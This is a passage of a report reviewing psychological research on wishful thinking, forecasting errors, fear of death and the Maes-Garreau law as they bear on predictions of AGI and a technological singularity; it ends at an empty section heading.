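Desirability bias is judging an outcome more likely because one wants it. R. Marks devised the standard experiment in 1951. She told children what share of a pack were picture cards and asked before each draw whether they expected one. A picture won the child a point with some packs and lost a point with others. When only one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw it if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. Undergraduates who played the same game with marked cards two years later showed a much weaker effect. Across all the packs, 61% expected the marked card when it won points and 48% when it lost them.

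Krizan and Windschitl found 17 research reports that had varied what participants wanted and measured what they then expected. In 12 pooled samples, with 841 adults who had to name the outcome of a game of chance, wanting an outcome raised the odds of predicting it by a factor of 2.26. This is roughly equivalent to predicting an outcome 60% of the time when people wanted it and 40% of the time when they didn't. Urging participants to be accurate, or paying them for accuracy, made no clear difference.

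When experimenters asked for a probability or a level of confidence instead, the bias disappeared. Across nine samples with 286 participants, the average difference between ratings of wanted and unwanted outcomes was 0.01 standard deviations, and about half of the studies leaned towards pessimism.

The most likely explanation is that people guess in favor of what they want when they have no other basis for choosing. Someone who knows that half the cards in a pack are marked can report a 50% chance of drawing one, but if they have to say "marked" or "unmarked", they must guess, and their wish decides the answer. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) call this biased guessing and support it with five experiments in *The desirability bias in predictions*. If they are right, much of the classic effect reflects how people guess and is only weak evidence of what they believe.

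Contests between people are closer to real forecasting, but Krizan and Windschitl found only seven experiments of this broader kind that manipulated what participants wanted. In two of them, the experimenter split participants into arbitrary teams for a darts match, and members of each team rated their own side's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. In another, offering participants a lottery ticket if the Dow Jones index moved by a certain amount did not change how likely they thought the move was. In a trivia contest, participants were too optimistic about their teammate on easy subjects such as fast food chains and too pessimistic about the same teammate on hard ones such as baroque music. The average effect was 0.20 standard deviations, which psychologists count as small. That average is probably too high, because it leaves out two experiments that found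 no effect but reported too little detail to be included.

Wishes may bias singularity forecasts more than they bias predictions in card games, though no experiment has measured this. Card players can work out the odds by counting the cards, but AGI forecasters have no obvious number to report, so wishes have more room to influence their forecasts. Krizan and Windschitl also suggest that people restrain themselves when they know that events will soon show whether they were right. A participant in a card game finds out within seconds, whereas Kurzweil published his date of 2045 forty years ahead.

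The experiments also suggest that wishes most easily affect forecasts stated without a probability, such as "AGI will arrive by 2029". A critic who wants to know whether hope has distorted someone's judgement should therefore ask for a probability first.

### Football fans and feedback

The laboratory results may be weak because people care little about a card game. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, therefore studied people with strong wishes. They asked fans of American football to predict the winner and margin of each game in the 2008 season, week by week. Their analysis covered the 386 fans who completed at least 14 of the 17 surveys. Fans could earn up to $3.50 a week, less a penalty for inaccuracy, and each week's best forecaster won a $50 gift card.

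On average, the fans' favourite teams won exactly half their games, but every week of the season fans picked their favourite to win at least 60% of the time. Fans were 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite. The difference was 16 points after the researchers controlled for the strength of the teams, the bookmakers' odds and how familiar the fan was with each side.

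The fans' bias was as strong at the end of the season, after four months of results, as it had been after four weeks. Yet over the season, their predictions for games involving their favourite teams became more closely correlated with the results. They got better at telling which games their team would win but still expected it to win too many. Similarly, a researcher who chose her field because she believed in it may have the expertise to judge better than outsiders which advances matter, and may still expect all of them too soon.

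The researchers could not assign favourite teams at random, so they tested whether wanting a win causes people to expect one by looking for patterns that other explanations could not easily explain. Fans were also too hopeful about teams they merely liked. Half the sample rated each week how badly they wanted their team to win, and their optimism rose and fell with the strength of that wish. The bias was largest when the bookmakers thought the game was close. When the odds gave a team a 50% chance, its fans picked it about 70% of the time.

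Massey and colleagues overstate this last result when they describe it as turning an even chance into a 70% probability. A fan who picks his team in seven out of ten close games may still think each one is a toss-up and guess in his team's favour, which is biased guessing again. Their better evidence is that fans' predicted margins were also biased, since a fan who really thought a game was a toss-up could have predicted a one-point win. They also acknowledge that some fans may have picked their team out of loyalty rather than belief, though loyalty seems unlikely to weaken when the game matters less.

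According to *Not by desire alone*, a later paper on the bias, studies like this one and others that assigned wishes at random have eased the doubts of 2007. That seems broadly fair. The evidence now supports a real effect, strongest where the outcome is unclear and the wish is strong. Forecasts of a singularity meet both conditions, for enthusiasts who long for it and for sceptics who would hate to have been wrong.

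### When fear produces denial

Most of these experiments offered people something to hope for, but *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) tested how they respond to a threat. In five experiments with 1,714 participants in total, people looked at a pattern on a screen and said which of two types it was. If it was one of the types, they faced a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock or, in most of the experiments, a loss of money in the eight seconds after they answered. Their answer didn't affect that risk, and they earned a bonus for being right, so it made sense to answer as accurately as possible.

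Participants were worse at recognising a pattern when it meant a possible shock or loss. The researchers kept switching which pattern signalled the threat, so the difference can't have come from one pattern being harder to see. People tended to see the safe pattern, more so when the image was ambiguous. In the first three experiments, looking harder did not make people more accurate, and raising the bonus for a correct answer did not reduce the bias, even in cases where it was raised by a factor of 200. In the fourth, participants could look at the pattern for as long as they liked, and a bigger bonus reduced the bias among those who used the time to get a better look.

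In the fifth experiment, Engelmann and colleagues described the money at stake as a loss to some participants and as a gain to others. Participants facing a loss again showed wishful thinking, but those offered a gain leaned slightly towards pessimism. The researchers think this difference may explain why earlier laboratory studies, which mostly offered prizes, had mixed results.

In these experiments, fear led people to underestimate danger, whereas critics of AI pessimists often assume that it leads people to exaggerate. Fear could likewise lead someone to decide that dangerous machines are impossible or a century away, because that belief is more comfortable. Anyone who attributes a forecast to fear therefore has to explain why fear pushed it in that direction. The experiments don't show which way fear pushes forecasts about AI, since participants faced a mild shock within seconds and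 could do nothing to prevent it, while people who worry about AI have years to act and many of them think they can. But the results do undermine the assumption that feelings don't influence sceptics.

### Errors that need no motive

People also make systematic mistakes about the future when they don't care what happens. Two of these mistakes matter a good deal for the singularity, and they bias forecasts in opposite directions.

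The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. This is an error because whenever both happen, the one also happens. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested professionals for it at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982 and published the result the next year in "Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning". Most of the 115 participants were analysts in industry, universities or research institutes. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

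The group that heard about Poland gave a figure more than three times as high, even though its scenario had to be less likely. No analyst contradicted himself, since each saw only one version. The invasion gave a reason for the break, and a story is easier to imagine when it includes a reason.

Writing about the singularity is full of such stories. A claim that machines will outthink people is more probable than a claim that they will do so by 2029 and that people will then merge with them by 2045. Each added detail makes Kurzweil's forecast more vivid but less likely. The same is true of a catastrophe story that specifies how a machine escapes, whom it deceives and what weapon it builds. Writing such a story isn't necessarily a mistake, because it can illustrate one path among many. Readers make a mistake when they find that path convincing and so become equally convinced of the general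 outcome.

People who extrapolate by intuition greatly underestimate the growth of a quantity that multiplies by the same factor in each period, an error called exponential growth bias. In the classic experiment, which Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published in 1975, ninety per cent of participants gave estimates below half of the correct answer, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it (summarised in Teichman and Zamir, 2022).

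In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar imagine an index that stands at 3 in 1971, 7 in 1972, 20 in 1973, 55 in 1974 and 148 in 1975. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index will reach 22,026 by 1980. They report that most participants in the earlier study had extrapolated numbers as if the growth rate in the exponent were about a fifth of its true value. A person who does exactly that expects only one year's growth over the next five years, and so predicts about 400 for 1980, a level the index will reach in 1976. Individual answers vary widely, because people also differ in how large a number they are willing to write down. When participants saw graphs instead of numbers, they extrapolated as if the growth rate were about a twenty-fifth of its true value.

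The size of the error depends on how the growth is presented. When Timmers and Wagenaar showed students in Utrecht a series that fell exponentially, the students underestimated the change much less, and about a quarter of them extrapolated correctly. Kurzweil could therefore have made his computing curve easier to grasp by plotting the same data as the falling price of a calculation. Doubling times help too. *Intuition and exponential growth*, an experiment on the spread of disease, told some participants that infections were rising by 26% a day, and their median answer was 15,000 when the correct one was about 999,000. Others were told of the same growth as a doubling every three days, and their median answer was 256,000, still only about a quarter of the correct number.

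The bias also affects how people perceive growth they have just lived through. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports a study in which participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of five days in March 2020 that had just passed. Their guesses rose almost in a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Overall, they understated the growth by 45.7%.

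Enthusiasts can fairly reply to some sceptics that a person who accepts that a trend will continue, but finds its consequences absurd, may be miscalculating them. But the correct answers in these experiments assume that the growth continues. Timmers and Wagenaar told participants to suppose that nothing would stop the trend. Outside the laboratory something usually does, and a person who expects less than exponential growth may be allowing for that. Modis and Kurzweil, for example, disagree about whether the curve will continue, so exponential growth bias doesn't explain their dispute.

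### How a long multiplication can mislead

The usual way to guard against a seductive story is to break it into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the estimates. This helps avoid the conjunction fallacy but can lead to another error.

If a forecast needs ten independent things to happen, each with an 80% chance, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Now suppose the steps are linked, so that success at the first raises the chance of each later step to 95%, whatever happens at the others, and failure at the first cuts it to 20%. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is now 0.8 × 0.95⁹, or about 50%. A forecaster who estimates each step separately and multiplies the results will still get 11%.

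A common forecasting mistake is to split an event into stages and multiply their probabilities as if the stages were independent. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at about 2%, by dividing the contest into six stages and giving Trump an even chance of surviving each. But a candidate who survives three stages has shown that he is stronger than he looked, so his chance at the fourth is better than even. Yudkowsky later used this forecast as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things happen, but the method would have been faulty even if he had lost.

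*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the most thorough use of the method on AGI. They entered it in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the probability of each of ten steps, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. The right-hand column below, added for this report, moves each of their estimates halfway towards certainty.

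| Step, by 2043 | Their estimate | Halfway to certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI exist | 60% | 80% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 70% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 58% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 80% |
| Chip and power production expand massively | 46% | 73% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 85% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not | 90% | 95% |
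| War does not | 70% | 85% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 97.5% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **12%** |

The right-hand column shows how sensitive the estimate is to its inputs. Neither 80% for the algorithms nor 85% for avoiding war is wildly optimistic, yet together, changes like these multiply the estimate by thirty and put it inside the judges' range. Removing all five possible derailments raises it only from 0.4% to about 1%. Most of the pessimism comes from the technical steps, above all the 16% for cost.

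If this forecast is too low, the cause is more likely to be the method or the inputs than wishful thinking. Both men work in AI, Sanders at OpenAI, and write that they are optimistic enough about the technology to invest their careers in it. They also say that the result surprised them and that they held a different view until recently. Sanders had placed near the top of several forecasting tournaments.

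They anticipated this objection, and concede that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They name two possible mistakes: a forecaster might overlook parallel routes to the same end, or use unconditional probabilities instead of conditional ones. They deny making either. They argue that their steps are general enough to cover many kinds of algorithm, and that they adjust several of their probabilities for success at earlier steps. In a world on its way to AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, but they also expect governments to regulate more and rivals to be more willing to go to war. So success at one step can make a later one harder, which the example with ten equal steps leaves out.

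This is a better defence than could be made for most such multiplications, but it does not fully answer the objection. The 60% for robots, for example, assumes that the world already has machines that learn faster than people and do a person's thinking for under $25 an hour. Companies could set enormous numbers of them to work on robot design. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree that progress would probably accelerate, but they still leave a 40% chance that good, cheap robots would not exist at scale by 2043. That may be right, since factories take time to build, but it needs more argument than an estimate that assumes only today's engineers are designing robots.

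The 16% for cost depends on a contestable input. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and use this as their best guide to what an AGI would need. Open Philanthropy had itself published a report in 2020 that judged 10¹⁵ more likely than not to be enough, which is at least 100,000 times less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do give an 80% chance that the true requirement is within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's in either direction. Someone who started from the lower figure would still get a much higher chance of a cheap AGI. Their estimate for chip production, another of the ten steps, would also rise because far fewer new chips would be needed.

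The 2043 deadline is more than sixteen years off, so it is too early to know whether the forecast is right. Developments since 2023 bear mainly on the first two steps. If the 22 researchers' tentative extrapolation to mid-2028 holds, the 60% estimate for the algorithms will look low. The extrapolation doesn't directly address the price of an hour's work or the supply of robots. The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 also suggests much more than a 1% chance by 2043. But its survey excluded physical work and did not require machines to work at human cost, so both its experts and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could be right.

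The paper's definition also limits what its low estimate implies about a singularity. An AI that did all the work of AI researchers but cost $500 an hour and could not fix a sink would not meet the definition, yet it might still start Good's feedback loop. According to the paper, such machines probably would not speed up hardware much, because chips are already close to physical limits on energy efficiency. If that is correct, success at the early steps does little to make the later ones more likely, and multiplying the estimates together is roughly sound. If machine researchers could instead find much more efficient software, the 16% estimate for cost would be too low, and so would several of the estimates after it.

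## The hope of escaping death and the dates people predict

The strongest wish a singularity could satisfy is the wish not to die. Kurzweil expects people to survive as stored minds, and others hope that superhuman machines will cure ageing before it kills them. Some critics suspect that fear of death leads people to believe in a technology that could save them, and that this belief then leads them to predict that it will arrive within their lifetime.

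Fear has to be linked to belief, and belief to dates, and the combined correlation is weaker than either link. Suppose fear affects dates only through belief, and the correlation at each link is 0.3, a respectable figure in psychology. The correlation between fear and dates is then 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, so differences in fear would account for less than 1% of the variation in dates. Fear might still explain what a few individuals predict, but it would explain little about forecasters in general.

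### How psychologists study the fear of death

Most experiments on the first link come from terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. They argued that people want to live but know they will die. To keep this knowledge from terrifying them, people rely on close relationships, self-esteem and a cultural worldview, a set of shared beliefs that gives life meaning and sets standards for living well.

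*Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic* explains that a worldview can offer two forms of immortality. Literal immortality means continuing to exist, for example in heaven or through reincarnation. Symbolic immortality comes from contributing to something that will outlast you, such as a family or a nation. Mind uploading would offer literal immortality to people who don't believe in any god.

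In the standard experiment, participants in the "mortality salience" condition write a few lines about the emotions that thinking about their own death arouses in them and what will happen to them physically when they die. A control group answers the same questions about something else, often dental pain, which is unpleasant but not fatal. Everyone then spends a few minutes on an unrelated task. This delay is needed because, according to the theory, people first push thoughts of death out of mind and only afterwards start defending their worldview. Finally, the experimenter measures that defence, for example by asking participants how much they dislike someone who wrote an essay criticising their country.

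A second technique measures how readily thoughts of death come to mind. Participants complete word fragments such as COFF_ _, which can become "coffee" or "coffin". If an attack on a belief leads them to write more death-related words, researchers infer that the belief had been helping to keep death out of mind.

### Reminders of death and belief in progress

*Things will get better* (2009), by the Dutch psychologist Bastiaan Rutjens and his colleagues, applied both techniques to the belief in progress. In their first experiment, people who had thought about their own death disagreed more strongly with an essay that called human progress an illusion. In the second, reading that essay brought more death-related words to mind. In the third, the researchers strengthened some participants' belief in progress, and reminders of death then had less effect on them.

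This seems to support the critics, since a singularity would be progress on a huge scale, but it may matter whether progress means better machines or better people. Rutjens (2012) tested the two separately in *Start making sense*. He gave 85 students an essay denying moral progress, an essay denying technological progress or a complaint about the Dutch railways. The students then completed word fragments, 11 of which allowed a death-related answer. They gave an average of 5.7 such answers after the moral essay, 4.7 after the technology essay and 4.5 after the railway complaint. The average for the moral essay differed significantly from that for the other two combined, but its difference from the technology essay alone narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The study therefore gives only weak grounds for treating the two kinds of progress differently.

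The second study used a larger sample, chosen to represent the Dutch population. The 276 participants wrote about either death or dental pain, then rated what they expected over the next decade on a scale from −10 (decline) to +10 (progress). Writing about death raised expected moral progress by about two points among the less religious but had no significant effect among the more religious. It did not change either group's expectations of technology. Pyszczynski (2016), in *A march to a better world?*, traced the lack of an effect among believers mainly to Protestants, who believed most strongly in inherent sin and were the most pessimistic about humanity's future.

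Reminders of death did not raise the amount of technological progress participants expected, even though the average slider ratings for technology, between 3 and 7 out of 10, left room for an increase. A defender of the hypothesis could object that more than 92% of participants expected progress anyway, which left few people to convert, but that does not explain why the amount they expected didn't rise.

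Rutjens's results count against a simple version of the first link, in which fear of death makes people put their faith in technology. They are weaker evidence about the singularity, because ten more years of ordinary technology won't save anyone from dying. Rutjens also cites earlier work in which people who felt they lacked control over their lives came to expect more progress of both kinds. So a person might look to technology because the world seems out of control, without thinking much about death.

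Other psychologists have studied faith in science. In 2013 Miguel Farias and his colleagues reported that nonreligious people who had thought about death agreed more strongly that science is the best way to understand the world, but their experiment had only 60 participants. *Meaning in Science as a Response to Existential Threat* (Zarzeczna and Preston, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, based on answers from 697 British and American participants, nearly all of them nonreligious. It was a registered report, which means a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected any data.

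Those who had written about death scored 4.61 out of 7 on the researchers' scale of "spirituality of science", the sense of meaning and connection that people get from scientific ideas. Those who had written about dental pain scored 4.52. The difference is 0.07 standard deviations, well within chance. In the researchers' Bayesian analysis, the data were about seven times more probable if death reminders had no effect than if they had one. This does not overturn Rutjens's results, because a person can expect machines to abolish death by 2045 without feeling awe at science.

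Zarzeczna and Preston also read what participants had written about dying, which researchers in this field rarely do. Only 35% expressed anxiety about it, and 29% said outright that they were not afraid. Excluding the unafraid participants did not produce an effect either. If so many people can contemplate their own death calmly, at least in a survey, then a hypothesis that assumes terror of death does not apply to everyone who expects a singularity.

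### Whether the method works

Doubts about experiments that remind people of death go beyond studies of science and progress. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) cites two meta-analyses. An early one, covering 277 experiments, found an average correlation of 0.35 between death reminders and people's reactions. A later one found about half that, and no robust effect on how strongly people defended their worldviews after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. Treger and colleagues also ran five studies intending to build on the classic effect, but it did not appear, and the average across the five did not differ significantly from zero.

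Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022), in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, tried to replicate the effect and registered their plans in advance. Neither 101 students in a Norwegian laboratory nor 784 Americans online became more patriotic after thinking about death. The American sample was more than 17 times larger than is typical in this field.

Another attempt to replicate the effect involved more than 2,000 participants in 21 laboratories. In some of these, the psychologists behind the original study advised on the procedure, in case earlier replications had failed because they were carried out poorly. Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022) report in *Many Labs 4* that the effect failed to replicate with or without this help. The result might have depended on which participants and laboratories the researchers counted, so statisticians reanalysed the data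 many times, varying these choices. Most of their analyses gave evidence against the effect, according to Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*.

*Registered Replication Report*, a study of 3,447 participants by researchers from 22 laboratories in 11 countries, confirmed the theory's claim that writing about death brings death-related thoughts to mind. It also found that the effect is stronger without a delay, which is a problem for a theory that emphasizes the delay. Researchers have had trouble reproducing the next step, in which people cling more tightly to their beliefs, and the first link of the chain depends on that step.

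Most of the failed replications measured patriotism, so they do not directly refute the findings on progress. But they make it unwise to put much weight on any single study that uses the same method, including the Dutch one with 276 participants. A few minutes of writing may also be unable to reproduce the fear of someone who has dreaded death for decades, but that would leave the critics without the experimental evidence they need.

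### Life extension and mind uploading

The hypothesis is most likely to hold for technologies that would prevent death. Pyszczynski, Greenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality salience, religiosity, and indefinite life extension*, reminded participants of death and then asked about medicine that could extend life indefinitely. Among the less religious, the reminder lowered belief in an afterlife and raised support for life extension. An essay presenting life extension as plausible had the same two effects. The drop in afterlife belief statistically accounted for the rise in support, which is consistent with people turning to life extension as they lost belief in an afterlife.

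Vail, Soenke and colleagues (2020), in *Natural, But Not Supernatural, Literal Immortality Affirmation Attenuates Mortality Salience Effects*, tested whether the prospect of medicine that extends life indefinitely comforts atheists. They gave 360 atheists a text supporting either an afterlife or indefinite life extension, and then had some of them think about death. Thinking about death led those who had read about the afterlife to defend their secular worldview more strongly, but it did not have this effect on those who had read about life extension. This fits the idea that atheists can take comfort from life extension but not from an afterlife. As with religion, though, the comfort a belief gives does not show that fear produced it.

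Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2024) drew a stronger conclusion from a smaller study than their data support. In *Afterlife Beliefs, Life Extension and Gender*, they reminded 110 students of death and gave each an article on life extension, the afterlife or a neutral topic, teleportation. They concluded that reading about life extension reduced death-related thoughts among men. Men who read about it completed an average of 1.6 death-related words, compared with 2.7 for men who read about the afterlife. But men who read about teleportation averaged 2.1, which was not significantly different from the life-extension group. The study included only 34 men, about 11 for each article.

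Surveys show that men like the idea of life extension more than women do. Lifshin, Helm and colleagues note this difference in *Women Want the Heavens, Men Want the Earth*, and add that religious people also usually take a more negative view. Women also face death, so fear of death alone can't explain these attitudes.

Most research on mind uploading has been about whether it is morally acceptable. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) had 1,007 people read a story in which a scientist injects himself with tiny robots that replace his brain cells one by one. His body collapses and he wakes up inside a computer. On a scale from 1 to 7, approval of his decision was 4.6 among readers who did not believe in an afterlife, 4.2 among those who were unsure, and 3.9 among believers. Approval was also somewhat lower among people who felt that their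 lives mattered in the larger scheme of things.

An earlier paper by the same research group, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues' *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, found that people with more anxiety about death judged uploading more favourably. This is the most direct support for the first link, since it involves lasting anxiety rather than a brief reminder. However, a passage from the paper, quoted in the LessWrong post *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*, reports that older people condemn uploading more than younger people do. If the nearness of death drove people towards uploading, older people should be keener. The researchers suggest that younger people are more accepting because they grew up with the idea in films and books.

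These findings are all about approval, support or comfort rather than forecasts, and someone can approve of uploading while thinking it impossible. Laakasuo and colleagues cite research that comes closer to measuring forecasts, in which highly religious people rated medical immortality as less plausible than others did. But believers might doubt it because they think people have souls that medicine can't preserve, which would explain the result without any fear of death. There is therefore some support for the first link in the case of technologies that promise survival, mostly from correlations and from a method that often fails to replicate.

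### How a lost chart became a law

The second link is easier to check, because the dates people predict can be compared with their ages. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, was the first to do this. Some of her colleagues seriously expected to copy their minds into machines. She collected all the public predictions of this she could find and plotted their dates against the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy. According to a book by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the years matched for every forecaster. Maes presented the idea in a 1993 talk at the Ars Electronica festival in Linz, "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She thought the desire for this kind of immortality was very male, perhaps because women who bear children have a more physical experience of making a copy of themselves.

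Maes never wrote up the talk and didn't keep the data, so the only remaining record is Brooks's recollection of her chart. Nobody can now check how many forecasters she included, how she found them or how closely the years matched.

In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, tried to replace the missing data. With a researcher's help, he gathered the predictions of the singularity that he could find. Half of them placed it within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming he lived to 100. Kelly took this as confirmation and proposed a law that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. He called it the Maes-Garreau law, adding the name of Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope attached to other technologies.

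Half falls short of most, and the assumed lifespan is generous, since Kelly gives his own generation about 80 years elsewhere in the same essay. The choice of lifespan matters a lot in Kurzweil's case. He will be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the singularity, so he would see it if he lived to 100 but not if he died at 80. By Maes's original standard of 70, he would miss it by 27 years.

Kelly's wording also makes the law very easy to satisfy. A 35-year-old who expects to live to 80 satisfies it by predicting AGI at any time in the next 45 years. Many predictions of any kind will fall within the forecaster's lifetime, because people seldom forecast more than a few decades ahead. Maes's observation was more striking, because her colleagues' dates supposedly fell right at the end of their lives, which would be hard to explain except by a wish to survive.

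Kelly himself suggests another explanation, that people find it hard to picture the world after their own death and so set their predictions within the time they can imagine. He points out that forecasters also expected China's economy to overtake America's, and the world's population to peak, around 2040, when most of his generation would be dead. These examples fit this explanation better than they fit the fear of death, because neither event would keep a baby boomer alive.

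### Testing the law on forecasts of AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the stricter version, in which dates cluster at the forecaster's death. They used a database of 257 AI predictions published since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had compiled. Of these predictions, 95 included a date for the arrival of human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range and the named year when a forecaster gave it a 50% chance.

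For 55 of the predictions, they could estimate when the forecaster would die and compare that year with the predicted arrival of AI. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death in either direction. Their graph covers thirty years on each side, so if the predictions had been spread evenly across it, about one in six, or nine, would have fallen in that ten-year window. There is no good reason to expect an even spread, but three extra predictions are too few to show the pattern Maes described.

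AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, from a project that studies the future of AI, takes a different approach to a later version of the same data. If everyone expected to die at 80 and predicted that AI would arrive the year before, a 30-year-old would predict it in 49 years and a 60-year-old in 19. The predicted time to AI would shrink by a year for every year of age, a correlation of −1. The actual correlation was −0.017. Older forecasters expected AI slightly sooner, but age accounts for only about 0.03% of the variation in predicted time to AI.

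These two results are good evidence that forecasters in general do not choose their dates for human-level AI according to when they expect to die, though some may. The database includes sceptics, people with no interest in living forever, and a few predictions for dates beyond 2100, so a handful of forecasters who followed the law perfectly could easily go unnoticed. Neither result refutes Kelly's looser version, since forecasters of all ages could say "twenty years" and most would still expect to live that long.

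A better objection is that human-level AI may be the wrong technology to test, because a machine that can do people's jobs would not save them from dying. AI Impacts points out that if people are trying to believe they will escape death, the pattern should be much stronger for events that could save them, such as uploading or a singularity. Maes's chart was about uploading. Her colleagues assumed that the first superhuman AI would quickly work out how to upload everyone, so they would have expected to be saved soon after it arrived. But many of the forecasters in the database made no such assumption.

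A fair test would therefore repeat Maes's chart with uploading dates and keep the data this time. It would also record when the same people expect something that won't save them from death, such as a permanent base on Mars. If only the uploading dates vary with the forecasters' ages, the wish to survive is a likely cause. If both sets of dates do, Kelly's explanation about the limits of imagination is more plausible.

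Comparing forecasts that one person makes at different ages would also help show whether the hope of escaping death influences the dates. If a forecaster chooses a date because she hopes to be saved from death, it should stay roughly the same as she grows older, because the year she expects to die hardly changes. Kurzweil has kept his date of 2045 for two decades, which fits this pattern, but he could also have kept it simply because he trusts his projection of computing progress.

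### The twenty-year habit and the misread column

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

The usual explanation for why forecasts stay about twenty years away also involves self-interest, but in careers rather than in escaping death. A researcher who predicts success in twenty years can present her work as important soon, and she will probably have retired or moved on before anyone can prove her wrong. Repeating the twenty-year forecast may also be reasonable if nobody can tell how much work remains.

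Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion was harsher. They wrote that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts and so seemed to add nothing, and many people repeated this. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the public data had no column identifying experts. It did have a column for how each prediction was reached, in which 62 predictions were marked "expert authority" and 33 were not.

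The entry seems to have meant that the prediction rested on expert judgement alone, so an AI researcher who gave reasons would have counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who repeated an expert's hunch would have counted as an expert. Ben Goertzel, who works on AGI, ended up among the non-experts, and the journalist Brad Darrach among the experts. Kurzweil, Good, Moravec, Brooks and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber appeared in both groups, because each had given reasons on some occasions and not on others. This overlap is part of the reason the two groups looked alike.

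In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala accepted the correction. He blamed a misunderstanding with Armstrong over what the column meant, and noted that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data. He still thinks experts are poor at predicting AI, since they disagree widely, many of their past predictions have failed, and they get almost no feedback to learn from. The mistake affects neither these reasons nor the tests of the Maes-Garreau law, which used the forecasters' ages instead of the column.

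Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by the forecasters' actual occupations. The table gives the share of each group's predictions that fell 10 to 25 years ahead and the share that fell more than 75 years ahead.

| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
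| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

After the correction, the groups look quite different, so the claim that expertise makes no difference no longer holds. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect human-level AI in 10 to 25 years, which may reflect who chooses to work on AGI. Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse, but he still saw a tendency to favour that range in every group except "others". The claim that people tend to predict AI about twenty years away therefore partly holds.

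### Whether hopeful people expect AI sooner

A forecaster's age is only an indirect sign of what she wants. AI Impacts suggested a more direct test, which is to ask people whether human-level AI would be good for society and when they expect it, then check whether those who think it would be good also expect it sooner. It reported no results from such a test.

Even if people who hope to escape death do predict earlier dates for the singularity, the link would be hard to interpret, because the expectation may have come before the hope. Asking people how much they want to live for centuries would separate the fear of death from general optimism about society, but it would not show whether the expectation or the hope came first.

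A lack of correlation would also be ambiguous, because some people predict early dates without hoping to escape death. Bill Joy wrote in *Wired* in 2000 that by 2030 computers would probably be powerful enough to realise the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec. If there are many forecasters like Joy, their early dates would offset those of the enthusiasts, and a survey could show no correlation even if hope had shifted many forecasts.

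## Why forecasts of doom attract belief

Bill Joy expected powerful machines by 2030 and dreaded them. Yudkowsky expects superhuman machines to kill everyone. Neither man wants what he predicts, so wishful thinking can't explain these forecasts. Fear isn't an obvious explanation either, because participants in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments tended to overlook a threat rather than exaggerate it. Critics who think something other than evidence persuaded AI pessimists therefore have to explain why such a terrible prediction would appeal to anyone.

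### Five possible attractions

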